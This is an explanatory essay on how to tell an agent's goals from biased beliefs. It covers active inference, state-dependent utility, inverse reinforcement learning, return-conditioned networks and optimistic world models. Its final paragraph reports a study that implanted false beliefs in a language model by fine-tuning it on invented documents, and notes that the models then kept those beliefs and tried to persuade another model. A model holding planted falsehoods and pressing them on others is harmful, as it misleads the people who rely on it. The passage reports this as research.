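*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) examines the usual way of writing goals as predictions, which sets an outcome's utility equal to the log of its prior probability. In Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. A softmax turns any list of utilities into probabilities whose logs differ from the utilities only by a constant, so the agent's choices stay the same. Gershman therefore calls this part of active inference a "notational variant" of Bayesian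 decision theory, provided that modellers may choose the probabilities to suit the utilities.

The theory makes predictions of its own only if an outcome's prior probability also has to match how often the agent expects it. Gershman mentions people born into poverty, who may rightly expect to lack basic goods. If someone goes hungry on six evenings out of ten and her prior reflects this, hunger has a utility of ln 0.6, or −0.51, and a meal ln 0.4, or −0.92. The theory then implies that she should prefer hunger, which is absurd. Defenders reply that evolution set the prior, but then the prior isn't her forecast for this evening, and the theory predicts the same choices as one with ordinary utilities, apart from the value it assigns to information.

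The score doesn't show whether C is a forecast or a wish. Sweeney and colleagues point out that the average of ln C is also a standard way to grade forecasters. Crawling to the rock gives the lizard an 83 percent chance of feeling warm and has an extrinsic value of −0.479. A forecaster who says 90 percent when the real chance is 83 percent gets the same average grade. She can raise her grade to −0.456 by changing her forecast to 83 percent, while the lizard has to find somewhere warmer to raise its score.

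### The complete class theorem

Some active inference researchers have a more general reason for describing behaviour in terms of priors, which is the complete class theorem. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. It is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, as Friston and colleagues state it in *What is value*, any admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and costs.

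If the nurse with the thermometer treats every patient with a high reading and nobody else, she treats 90 percent of patients with a fever and 20 percent of those without one. This rule is admissible. The reverse rule, treating only patients with normal readings, is not admissible because it would treat 10 percent of patients with a fever and 80 percent of those without one.

A clinician believes that one patient in ten has a fever and that missing a fever is three times as bad as treating someone needlessly. After a high reading, she puts the probability of fever at one in three. If one needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1/3 × 3 = 1 if she doesn't treat and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 if she does, so she treats. A colleague believes that one patient in four has a fever and that the two mistakes are equally bad. After a high reading, the colleague puts the probability of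 fever at 60 percent and also treats.

The two nurses would treat the same patients, even with a better thermometer. Each nurse's decision depends on the prior odds of fever multiplied by how much worse the nurse considers a missed fever than an unnecessary treatment. This product is 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 for the first nurse and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 for the second. If one patient in ten really has a fever, the second nurse has a biased belief and the first has a strong aversion to missed fevers, but their treatment records would look the same.

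Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the pair of prior and cost isn't necessarily unique. They say that active inference resolves this, in one sense, by replacing costs with prior beliefs. But that is a choice of description, which amounts to describing the first nurse as if she were the second.

The theorem is also narrower than some of its uses suggest. *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces* (Brown, 1981), which Friston and colleagues cite, covers most estimation problems with finitely many possible observations. Brown builds the admissible rules in steps, each optimal for a modified version of the problem, so a single prior may not be enough. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to argue that networks that minimise a certain kind of cost function are implicitly performing active inference. This shows that such a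 network has a Bayesian description, but not that the description is unique.

*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* goes further and suggests that any behaviour, even pathological behaviour, is optimal under some prior. This drops the condition that the behaviour be admissible. No belief about how common fever is would make the reverse rule optimal for a nurse who wants to treat fevers and avoid needless treatment. The claim would hold if we could also change what she wants, since any behaviour is optimal for a nurse who doesn't care what happens to her patients. A therapist may still find it useful to ask what a patient would have to believe for their behaviour to make sense, but could equally ask what the patient would have to want.

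### Trading probability for utility

Economists have known about this problem for decades. They call it the problem of state-dependent utility, because it arises when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates it with a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, so she would gain $90,000 if he doesn't recover and lose $10,000 if he does.

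If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. But she might value money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. The table shows three women who would all be indifferent about the insurance:

| Chance of recovery | Value of a dollar if he recovers | Value of a dollar if he doesn't | Chance × value, recovery | Chance × value, no recovery |
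|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only the last two columns affect each woman's choices, so the three women would also agree about every other bet on his recovery. In general, no choice between bets changes if we multiply the probability of a state by any positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number, as long as the new probabilities add up to 1.

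Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory of subjective probability, avoided the problem by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state. He admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, quoted by Tsakas, that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". The assumption selects the first row of the table. As Tsakas points out, someone's choices can be consistent with the assumption even if it is false of them.

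Planning models in active inference make a similar assumption when they use the same preferences over observations (C) in every hidden state. A researcher who fits such a model to an animal's choices may get precise estimates of its beliefs, but those estimates depend on this assumption about its preferences.

Jeffrey's theory of decision has a similar problem even if outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey ranked propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. A proposition's desirability is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's own actions have probabilities too, as they do in active inference. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which pairs of probability and utility produce the same ranking. If average utility is zero,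 we can turn one pair, p and u, into another with

p′ = p·(1 + c·u) and u′ = u / (1 + c·u)

where c is any number that keeps 1 + c·u positive. Here is an example with c = 0.5:

| Weather | Probability, first agent | Utility, first agent | Probability, second agent | Utility, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mild | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cold | 0.33 | −1 | 0.17 | −2 |

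Learning that it won't be cold has a desirability of 0.5 for the first agent and 0.4 for the second. Both agents rank this news below a warm day and above a mild one, and they agree about every other combination. But the first agent thinks warm and cold days are equally likely, while the second thinks a warm day is three times as likely as a cold one. Whenever c is positive, the transformation moves probability towards the outcomes the agent likes. An optimist and an unbiased agent can therefore have the same preferences. The probabilities are unique only if there is no limit to how good or how bad outcomes can be, because c must then be zero.

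Even if these agents make the same choices, there may still be a fact about which one we are dealing with. Tsakas notes that many decision theorists treat a belief as a parameter in a model, without much concern for whether anyone holds it. This is enough for predicting choices between bets, but *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions which yield the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent. One of the three women, for example, is much less hopeful than the others and would probably give a different answer if a friend asked how her husband was doing.

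### Agents that reason badly

All these agents choose well by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their "planner" is whatever turns an agent's reward into behaviour, including the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour in question.

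A lizard that crawls to a sunny rock may like warmth and plan well. It may instead like cold and always choose the worst plan, or have no preferences and crawl there anyway. Or it may like crawling for its own sake and never think beyond the next move.

This matters to anyone who wants to help the lizard. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, the lizard's behaviour is consistent with some reward under which the helper's loss is at least half of the worst possible loss. For example, a helper who has to either heat or cool the ground could toss a coin, but the average loss would still be half of the worst possible loss.

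Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't dismiss the stranger explanations as too complicated, because they are among the simplest. Their measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A planner that ignores the reward takes little more code than the behaviour itself, and any other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that the agent likes cold and plans badly, also adds very little code. A realistic account of human goals and biases would probably be longer than the explanations that do without them.

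The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the realistic account would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and argue only that their result holds for reasonable languages. They conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions that observation can't provide. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

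This is a strong argument against a method that would work for every conceivable agent. It has less force if researchers assume that the agent plans sensibly, though perhaps with false beliefs about the world.

### Estimating beliefs from known goals

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that the agent knows what its actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead used tasks with known goals to estimate what people believed about the effects of their actions, then used those beliefs to infer goals in new tasks.

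Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that people tend to choose the actions that would work best if their beliefs were true. It then searches for the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable. With only one task, it can infer extremely optimistic beliefs. For example, if someone steers towards a target, it may infer that they expect to arrive immediately, whatever they do. Reddy and colleagues reduced this problem by using several targets, because the same beliefs then had to explain movement towards all of them. They also tried limiting the results a person could expect from an action to places that some action could really reach.

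They tested this with simulated users on a grid of 49 squares. The users had mixed up the four direction buttons, so they might press "left" to go down. The estimates of the users' beliefs about the buttons became more accurate as the number of targets rose. In another simulation, a user steered as if moving objects had no inertia, and the method correctly inferred this false belief.

Once Reddy and colleagues had estimated a user's beliefs, a standard method could infer accurate rewards from the user's mistaken actions. The same method failed when they assumed that the user understood the buttons. They also tried estimating rewards and beliefs together, using a variant of an algorithm from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016). This did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first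 from known goals.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which could be at any of nine sites. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this estimate of the players' beliefs to build an assistant. For each command, it calculated where the player expected the craft to go and issued whatever command would take it there.

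Players landed significantly more often with the assistant. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that they had landed between the flags rose from 1.92 to 4.00. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

These results show that the estimates were useful, but are weaker evidence that the players had a false belief about the game's speed. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which would help anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues also accept that people may know how something works but rely on a simpler model because they can't plan with that knowledge.

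### Estimating both at once

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate an expert's rewards and beliefs together, without using tasks whose goals are already known. They note that an expert might take an action because it leads to something valuable or because the expert overestimates its chance of success, and that without some further constraint "one cannot disentangle the effect of truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics".

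The constraint they add is a prior assumption that the expert understands the world well. They choose the rewards and beliefs that maximise the average of

ln(probability of the expert's action) + λ · ln(probability the expert gave to what happened next)

λ sets how accurate the expert's beliefs are assumed to be. If it is close to zero, the estimates depend only on the expert's actions. As it rises, the estimated beliefs also have to predict what really happened after each action.

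They tested this on 100 recorded journeys across a grid of 25 squares. The simulated expert wanted to reach the top right corner and had no false beliefs. A perfect estimate would have given the corner a score of 1 and every other square 0. With λ at 0.001, the corner scored only 0.21, and some distant squares also scored highly. The corner scored 0.43 with λ at 0.5 and 0.41 with λ at 10. A conventional method that first learned how the grid worked and then estimated the rewards gave the corner 0.36.

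At the lowest setting, the method wrongly inferred that the expert believed it could move diagonally, which the grid didn't allow. These imaginary short cuts tended to point towards the goal, so the method attributed optimistic beliefs to an unbiased expert and underestimated the strength of the expert's preference for reaching the corner.

Wei and colleagues also tested two versions of their method on simulated robots, and these outperformed the other algorithms in six of nine tests. But the tests measured how well the robots moved, and a robot can move well even if the method separates rewards from beliefs incorrectly. The method also separates the two by assuming that the expert has few false beliefs, so it can't settle whether that assumption is true. Wei and colleagues leave biased human experts to future work.

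### Which evidence separates them

Watching an agent in several environments doesn't always separate its goal from a biased belief. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, it can reveal an optimal agent's reward, except for its scale, if the environments cover every way the world could work. It may not reveal an irrational agent's reward, because the agent's planner can be irrational in the same way in every environment. The two heat-seeking agents would also behave alike in every environment, since their equations are the same.

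Observing behaviour in several environments helps tell a goal from a biased belief if only one of the two changes between environments and the observer knows which. In the *Lunar Lander* study, the landing site changed while the player's understanding of the game presumably stayed much the same. The nine sites would be much less informative to an observer who didn't know where the player was supposed to land.

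Knowing the agent's beliefs in even one case can be enough. Suppose a doctor tells each of the three women that her husband has a 50 percent chance of recovering, and she believes it. For insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, the woman in the first row would now pay up to $50,000, the second $25,000 and the third about $14,300. From these amounts we can work out how much more each woman values money if he recovers than if he doesn't. If that hasn't changed, we can then infer what she believed before she saw the doctor. Tsakas describes several proposals of this kind, but notes that many rely on hypothetical choices, which makes them cumbersome.

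Watching the women learn would not tell them apart. Suppose a scan gives a good result for 80 percent of patients who will recover and 20 percent of those who won't. After a good result, the last two columns of the table become 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 for all three women. Their updated beliefs differ, as their original ones did, but they still agree about every bet. Bayesian updating multiplies each side of the comparison by a number that is the same for all three women, so they would go on agreeing after any series of scans.

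The frequency of an agent's choices may contain more information. Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019) shows that an observer can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how choices vary under two sources of information, if one source is strictly more informative than the other. One source is enough if the observer knows how its signals depend on the state. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes a possible use in detecting taste-based discrimination, such as an employer rejecting applicants out of dislike rather than because of how he expects them to perform.

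Frequencies matter in the scan example because the first woman expects a good result 74 percent of the time and the third only 56 percent. If we saw many women like one of them, we could tell from the mix of choices after the scans which row they belonged to, provided their beliefs were right on average, so that good results were as common as they expected. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, uses richer data on choices that allow an observer to test whether beliefs match the real process and to identify those that don't.

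Watching an agent learn can also help, if the observer knows what learning changes. UCI Social Sciences' *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), an announcement of a talk by Lu, lists two assumptions: the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and new information doesn't alter its tastes. If we also assume that a lizard's liking for warmth or for a particular rock doesn't depend on how sunny the rock usually is, we can test the lizard with a rock that keeps turning out to be cold. A lizard that went there for warmth will eventually stop, while one that likes the rock itself will keep going. The test fails if the lizard never revises its belief about the rock, since it will then keep going even if it wants warmth, or if it learns its preferences by counting.

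Tsakas adds a second uncertain fact, which he calls a proxy, so that we don't have to watch the agent learn. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which half the patients get a placebo. His wife knows this but doesn't know which he got. She cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care whether he had the drug. We can offer her bets on whether he had the drug that count only if he recovers. She then wins or loses money only in that case, so how much she values a dollar there doesn't affect which bets she takes. We can also offer her bets that count only if he doesn't recover.

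If her bets imply a 60 percent chance that he had the drug if he recovers and a 20 percent chance if he doesn't, she must think he has a 75 percent chance of recovering in the trial. Only that figure gives the known 50 percent chance that he had the drug (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5). Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 60 percent. She would have believed the same without the trial, so she is the woman in the third row.

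The method still needs an assumption about what she cares about. If the drug had unpleasant side effects, for example, she might still care after he recovered whether he had taken it. Tsakas argues that people can choose a proxy for which the assumption is easy to defend, but *Do bets reveal beliefs?* argues that any complete solution to state-dependent utility has to use preferences that extend beyond choices. Researchers can also examine and change an artificial network's internal variables.

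## Does a setpoint test for goals still work on such networks?

Someone who can open up an agent and change its internal variables can apply the setpoint criterion directly, as three checks on a variable:

- Arrival: the system acts to bring something it senses to the variable's value.
- Recovery: the system returns to that value after something pushes it away.
- Shift: if we change the variable, the place where behaviour settles changes to match.

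The results differ between four designs:

| Design | What passes all three checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The dial setting | The test finds the goal |
| One-step agent | The expected state, even if it is only a stubborn mistake | The test can't tell a goal from a false belief |
| Planner with a separate C | C, but also a belief about where to find what C favours | The test finds the goal and a belief |
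| Planner with a biased model | A blend of odds and preferences | There is no separate goal to find |

Even for a thermostat, a tester needs more than the shift check. Some thermostats add a correction to the raw sensor reading. If the correction is −2 and the dial is set to 20, a room at 22 degrees reads as 20 and the boiler stops. Changing the correction therefore moves the temperature at which the room settles, just as turning the dial does. But the correction fails the arrival check, because the thermostat does not bring the room to −2 degrees.

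In the one-step agent, the hand goes to an expected position of 10, returns there after a knock, and goes to 12 if we change the expectation to 12. It does this whether the designer wanted the hand at 10 or misinformed the agent about where its hand was. (For the Lorenz agent, the checks would have to use a path instead of a position.)

The agent's current estimate can also pass the test if we hold it at a new value. If we nudge the estimate from 10 to 12 and let go, it quickly drifts back and the hand hardly moves. If we hold it at 12, the hand follows, because the push on the hand depends on the gap between the estimate and the reading. Holding an estimate in place can therefore make it act as a setpoint.

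Suppose the planner is a lizard that prefers warmth and can go to a sunny rock on the left or a shaded one on the right. It knows which is which, so it goes left. If we change C so that it prefers cold, it goes right. If we leave C alone and change B so that it believes the sunny rock is on the right, it also goes right. It returns there if we carry it away, and it goes left again if we change the belief back. A tester who recorded only the lizard's position would mistake this belief for a goal.

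Recording temperature would help distinguish the two changes. The lizard ends up feeling cold after either one, but after the change to B, C still encodes a preference for warmth. The test works here only if the tester already knows that the lizard cares about temperature, which is much of what the tester was trying to find out.

In the planner with a biased model, a single distribution combines the odds and the preferences. Changing it changes where the lizard goes, but the tester can't tell whether they changed a preference or a belief. The agent that Tschantz and colleagues built avoids this problem by keeping an unbiased forecast alongside its biased model, so it belongs with the planners that have a separate C. Millidge and colleagues relate the biased version to embodied theories of the mind, in which perception and action are one continuous flow. Someone who holds such a theory could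 say the tester is wrong to expect a separate goal.

### Asking a network for a score

Trained networks don't come with labelled tables, but in return-conditioned sequence models the operator supplies something that looks like a goal. The best known of these models is the Decision Transformer (2021), which uses the same type of network as today's chatbots. It learns from records of past attempts at a task. For each step, a record contains the situation, the action and the return, which is the total reward that still lay ahead. The network learns to predict the action from the rest. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the operator then chooses a target return, and the network predicts actions to match it.

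During training, the network's input includes the return each attempt actually earned. That return isn't known yet when the network is used, so the operator enters the return they want instead. This target is both a request and a forecast, and the network processes it as information about how the attempt will turn out.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data this amounts to Bayes' theorem:

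P(action | return) = P(action) × P(return | action) / P(return)

P(action) is how often the agents in the records took that action in the same situation. The formula is correct for a question about the past, but using it to choose an action can lead to a bad choice.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between three actions, each of which appears equally often in the records. A safe action always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The other gamble never returns exactly 1. If the operator asks for 1, the network chooses the safe action twice as often as the first gamble, because the safe action is twice as likely to have returned 1. It therefore chooses the safe action two times out of three, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or −0.17. More data won't help, since the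 network has already learned the correct ratio.

A Decision Transformer trained on this task had a best average return of −0.02. Conservative Q-Learning, a conventional method that estimates the value of each action, scored 1. Another task was a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and a player wins by making a tile worth 128. The Decision Transformer won 57 percent of its games at best, compared with 70 percent for the conventional method. Using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5 percent of them made no difference.

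A request can also make the network gamble every time. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 10 and another gives 100 with a probability of 0.01. If the operator asks for 100, the network always chooses the second action, because only that action has ever produced 100. Its average return is 1. The earlier agent that assumed its own success made a similar mistake, but here the optimism comes from the operator's request and isn't stored in the network.

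The habits of earlier players also affect what the network does. Suppose a good action wins 90 percent of the time and a bad one wins 10 percent, but earlier players chose the good action in only 10 of 100 games and the bad one in the other 90. Each action then produces 9 wins, so a network given a win as its target picks each action half the time. It wins 50 percent of its games instead of the 90 percent it would win by always choosing the good action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this case to show that a better target can't always solve the problem, since winning and losing are the only results on record.

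They also prove that the problem shrinks as the world becomes more predictable. If each step rewards the agent with between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance of a surprise at each step, α is the share of records that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. For a task of five steps, with ε at 0.001 and α at 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.3. With no surprises it is zero.

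So a requested return passes the arrival and shift checks in a predictable world, provided the records contain enough attempts that achieved it. When outcomes depend more on luck, it can fail both, even though the operator wants the same return. Recovery is also unreliable. Operators normally subtract each reward from the target as it arrives, so a network asked for a return of 10 has a target of 6 after collecting 4. If it loses 3 instead, the target rises to 13. This resembles a thermostat's response to an open window, but the network has little basis for choosing an action if few or no records contain a return of 13.

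### Taking luck out of the request

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a network can reliably achieve a request if and only if we would learn nothing about the agent's luck from knowing that the request came true. In a game of chance, "I played safe" meets this condition but "I won" does not.

Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded attempts into groups. It trains the grouping so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict what the world will do next. It then replaces each attempt's return with the average for its group. In the gambling task, each action can have its own group, so a request for 1 leads only to the safe action. ESPER scored 1 on that task and won 81 percent of its games of 2048. It also scored 0.99 out of 1 in Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes left a column unguarded. The Decision Transformer did worse there, but Paster and colleagues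 give its best score as 0.8 in one place and no more than 0.2 in another, so the size of the gap is unclear.

Yang and colleagues remove luck from the request in a different way. They train a network to summarise the rest of each recorded attempt, but penalise it for including information about rewards or events that the agent couldn't control. Before acting, the agent considers many possible summaries, uses a separate network to estimate the average return for each, and acts on the one with the highest estimate. The request now describes how the agent will behave, and a separate estimate determines which behaviour to request. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists both methods among the remedies for over-optimism, along with one that uses an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

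*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses advantages to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A separate value network estimates how close each attempt is to success. During training, the robot's network receives the text "Advantage: positive" with actions that raised this estimate by more than a set threshold, and "Advantage: negative" with the rest. In use, it receives the positive label. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The label, new practice and human corrections all contributed to these gains.

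The label can still reflect some luck, because an advantage estimated from one attempt depends on what happened to follow the action. But it no longer specifies an outcome for the robot to expect, so it is a poor fit for the setpoint test. Changing the label to "negative" would probably make the robot work worse, but the robot doesn't bring any sensed quantity to "positive". The value network and the people who judged each attempt determined what counts as success, and the robot needs neither of them while it works. Someone who tested only the working robot might therefore learn that the label affects how well it performs without learning what counts as success.

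### World models that expect good luck

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a network that predicts what will follow each action, so that an agent can practise without acting in the real world. Designers usually train it to be accurate. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) instead train the model and the agent on the same objective, producing sequences of events that look realistic and have high returns. The best model under this objective gives each sequence its real probability multiplied by its return, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

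Suppose the wind is equally likely to carry a boat to a harbour, with a return of 3, or to a mudbank, with a return of 1. The best model gives the harbour a probability of 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75 percent. An agent that trusted this model would expect an average return of 2.5, but the real average is 2.

To prevent this, Eysenbach and colleagues correct the agent's score for each outcome:

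score = ln(return) + ln(real probability / model's probability)

For the harbour this is ln 3 + ln(0.5/0.75), and for the mudbank it is ln 1 + ln(0.5/0.25). Both equal ln 2, the logarithm of the real average. The model is biased in favour of the harbour, but the agent's valuation of the trip is correct. (In practice the agent doesn't know the real probabilities, so another network learns to distinguish real events from imagined ones and estimates the ratio.)

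In a test of this on a grid, random noise pushed the agent equally in every direction, but in the agent's learned model, the noise pushed it towards the goal. The agent learned the task faster than one that used a conventional method with a perfectly accurate model, which suggests that a false belief can make learning easier.

Eysenbach and colleagues left the correction out of the agent's score in their robot experiments because it discouraged exploration. One model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. Another gave a running robot a better chance of staying upright after tripping than it really had. The method still performed about as well as a leading one on three movement tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. But they suggest that their model may have been more accurate on the manipulation tasks, so optimism may not explain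 the improvement.

A tester who found the model's prediction of a sliding puck would have trouble deciding whether it was a goal or a biased belief. The prediction is false, and it exists partly because training favoured high rewards, but it describes how pucks move rather than what the robot is trying to achieve.

In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) add a weaker bias to two existing systems, DreamerV3 and STORM. They train the world model mainly to fit the agent's experience, but also push it slightly towards imagining events that lead to high rewards. They want to keep the agent from getting stuck like the tumbling bacterium, which never tried running.

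On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each, the bias raised DreamerV3's average score from 97 to 153 percent of a human player's. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of that gain, and in Krull the median score fell. The evidence that the bias helps is stronger for tasks with rare rewards, where exploration matters most. The strength of the bias was 0.0001, and a strength of 0.1 led to poor results in a test on one of the tasks with rare rewards.

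According to the theory behind the method, the bias has to fade to zero, but slowly enough for the agent to explore first. The model then converges on the truth. The optimistic belief is a temporary aid to learning, and the agent keeps seeking reward after the belief becomes accurate. Mete and colleagues kept the bias constant in their main experiments, so the theory's guarantee doesn't cover them.

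### Optimism without a wish

World models can also become optimistic without anyone biasing them towards reward. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that received the actions from a failed attempt to lift a milk carton, but generated a video of the robot lifting the carton cleanly. The model had seen mostly successful attempts in training, so it predicted another success.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this in models that other researchers had released for controlling robots. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. One of the models predicted success for 79 percent of a set of 484 failures.

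They point out that a model can fit its training data without learning what difference an action makes. If the data contain only one action for each situation, and it always succeeds, a model that predicts success from the situation alone fits as well as one that predicts it from the action. Further training on verified failures and successes reduced the share of failures that the model expected to succeed to 30 percent, but raised the share of successes that it expected to fail from 31 to 38 percent.

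A model can have a low rate of optimism and still be inaccurate. On another set of tasks, the released model predicted success for under 3 percent of failures, but it also predicted failure for almost every success.

A tester can't assume that a network's optimistic prediction expresses a preference. The prediction of a sliding puck came from training that favoured rewards, but the prediction of a lifted carton came from a shortage of failures in the data.

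### Is a fixed prediction simply a setpoint?

A defender of active inference can say that these distinctions don't matter when a prediction never changes. If a number stays the same whatever the evidence, and the agent moves the world towards it, it is a setpoint, whatever its designer calls it. On this view, a prediction is a belief if the agent can revise it and a goal if the agent can only make it true, so goals written as predictions can still be told from beliefs.

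Writing a goal as a prediction works for a cruise control, which uses its target speed only to adjust the throttle. It works less well when an agent uses the same prediction to make other decisions. Suppose someone in an office wants it to be 20 degrees and hears that the boiler has broken. They should expect the temperature to fall to, say, 12, but they still want 20, so they have a reason to fetch a heater. If a single prediction had to be both their expectation and their goal, they would either keep it at 20, expect to stay warm and not fetch the heater, or lower it to 12 and stop aiming for 20.

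A goal and a biased belief should also lead to different behaviour when something blocks the agent's actions. Suppose we strap the hand down at 0 while the one-step agent expects it to be at 10. If 10 is a belief about where the hand is, the agent should give it up. If 10 is a goal, the agent should recognise that the hand is at 0, keep 10 as its target and look for a way to undo the strap. The agent does neither, and keeps its mistaken estimate of 9 for as long as the strap holds.

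A requested return has the same problem. Suppose the chance of winning 100 in Yang and colleagues' example drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The operator may still want 100, but a sensible forecast of the gamble's return falls from 1 to 0.1. A network trained on records with the new odds would still gamble every time the operator asked for 100.

Trained networks raise a further difficulty for the defence. Designers often stop a network from learning before they use it, which fixes everything it has learned, including its mistakes. By the defender's rule, a mistaken prediction that the agent happens to make true would become a goal when training stopped and a belief again if training resumed. The mountain car's outdated expectation of helpful forces would therefore change from a goal to a belief if the experimenters switched learning back on.

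The robots' goals in Xu and colleagues' study didn't depend on their inflated predictions of success. On the tasks with the 484 failures, further training lowered the average value the model gave to failing actions from 0.60 to 0.30, while the robot's success rate fell only from 98.4 to 94.8 percent. Part of that fall came from training for longer, since the same amount of training without the altered actions lowered the rate to 96.4 percent. In a different simulator, one version of the training cut a robot's success at opening drawers from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. That may be partly because the network also learned to copy the failed actions, since the robot did somewhat better when Xu and colleagues stopped training the network to predict those actions.

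## Which tests could separate the two inside a trained network?

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between a red room and a blue room. Agent G has a goal. It prefers red rooms, so its C gives 0.9 to seeing red and 0.1 to seeing blue. Agent B has a biased belief. It doesn't care about colour but prefers food, so its C gives 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding none. It believes that red rooms have food and blue ones don't. In fact, all the rooms are empty, and G knows this.

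Both agents can see exactly where they are, and we leave out any value they place on exploring, so a plan's score is its risk. For G, the risk is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, in the red room and ln(1/0.1), or 2.303, in the blue room. B's risks are the same because it is sure of finding food in the red room and none in the blue room. The softmax therefore gives both agents a 0.90 probability of choosing red.

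Both agents also go back to red if someone carries them out, so a tester can't distinguish them with the recovery check or with any number of recorded choices like these. The tester has to create a situation in which liking red and expecting food lead to different results.

### Contrary evidence

The obvious thing to try is to show B that it is wrong. Suppose both agents visit 90 red rooms and find them all empty. B keeps a tally of red rooms with and without food. If its belief weighs as much as 10 observations, the tally starts at 10 rooms with food and none without, and ends at 10 out of 100. B now expects food in a red room 10 percent of the time and chooses red with a probability of 0.63. (It doesn't drop to 0.5, because a small chance of food is still better than none.)

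If the belief weighs as much as 1,000 observations, B still gives food a probability of 92 percent after the 90 empty rooms. It even chooses red slightly more often than before, because a forecast of 92 percent is closer to its C than certainty was. The test becomes sharper if the tester also puts food in 90 blue rooms and shows them to both agents:

| What the agents have seen | G chooses red | B chooses red (belief worth 10) | B chooses red (belief worth 1,000) |
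|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90 empty red rooms | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 90 empty red rooms and 90 blue rooms with food | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

A stubborn belief can therefore look like a goal if this is the only test used. It would take 9,000 empty red rooms to bring the stubborn B down to 0.63, and a tester who stopped after a few hundred would probably conclude that it preferred red.

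Language models can hold beliefs this stubborn. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A second model then spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The trained models mostly kept their false beliefs and often tried to persuade the second model. Telling them that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles made only a slight difference. Letting a separate reasoning model think for up to 1,200 extra tokens made almost no difference.

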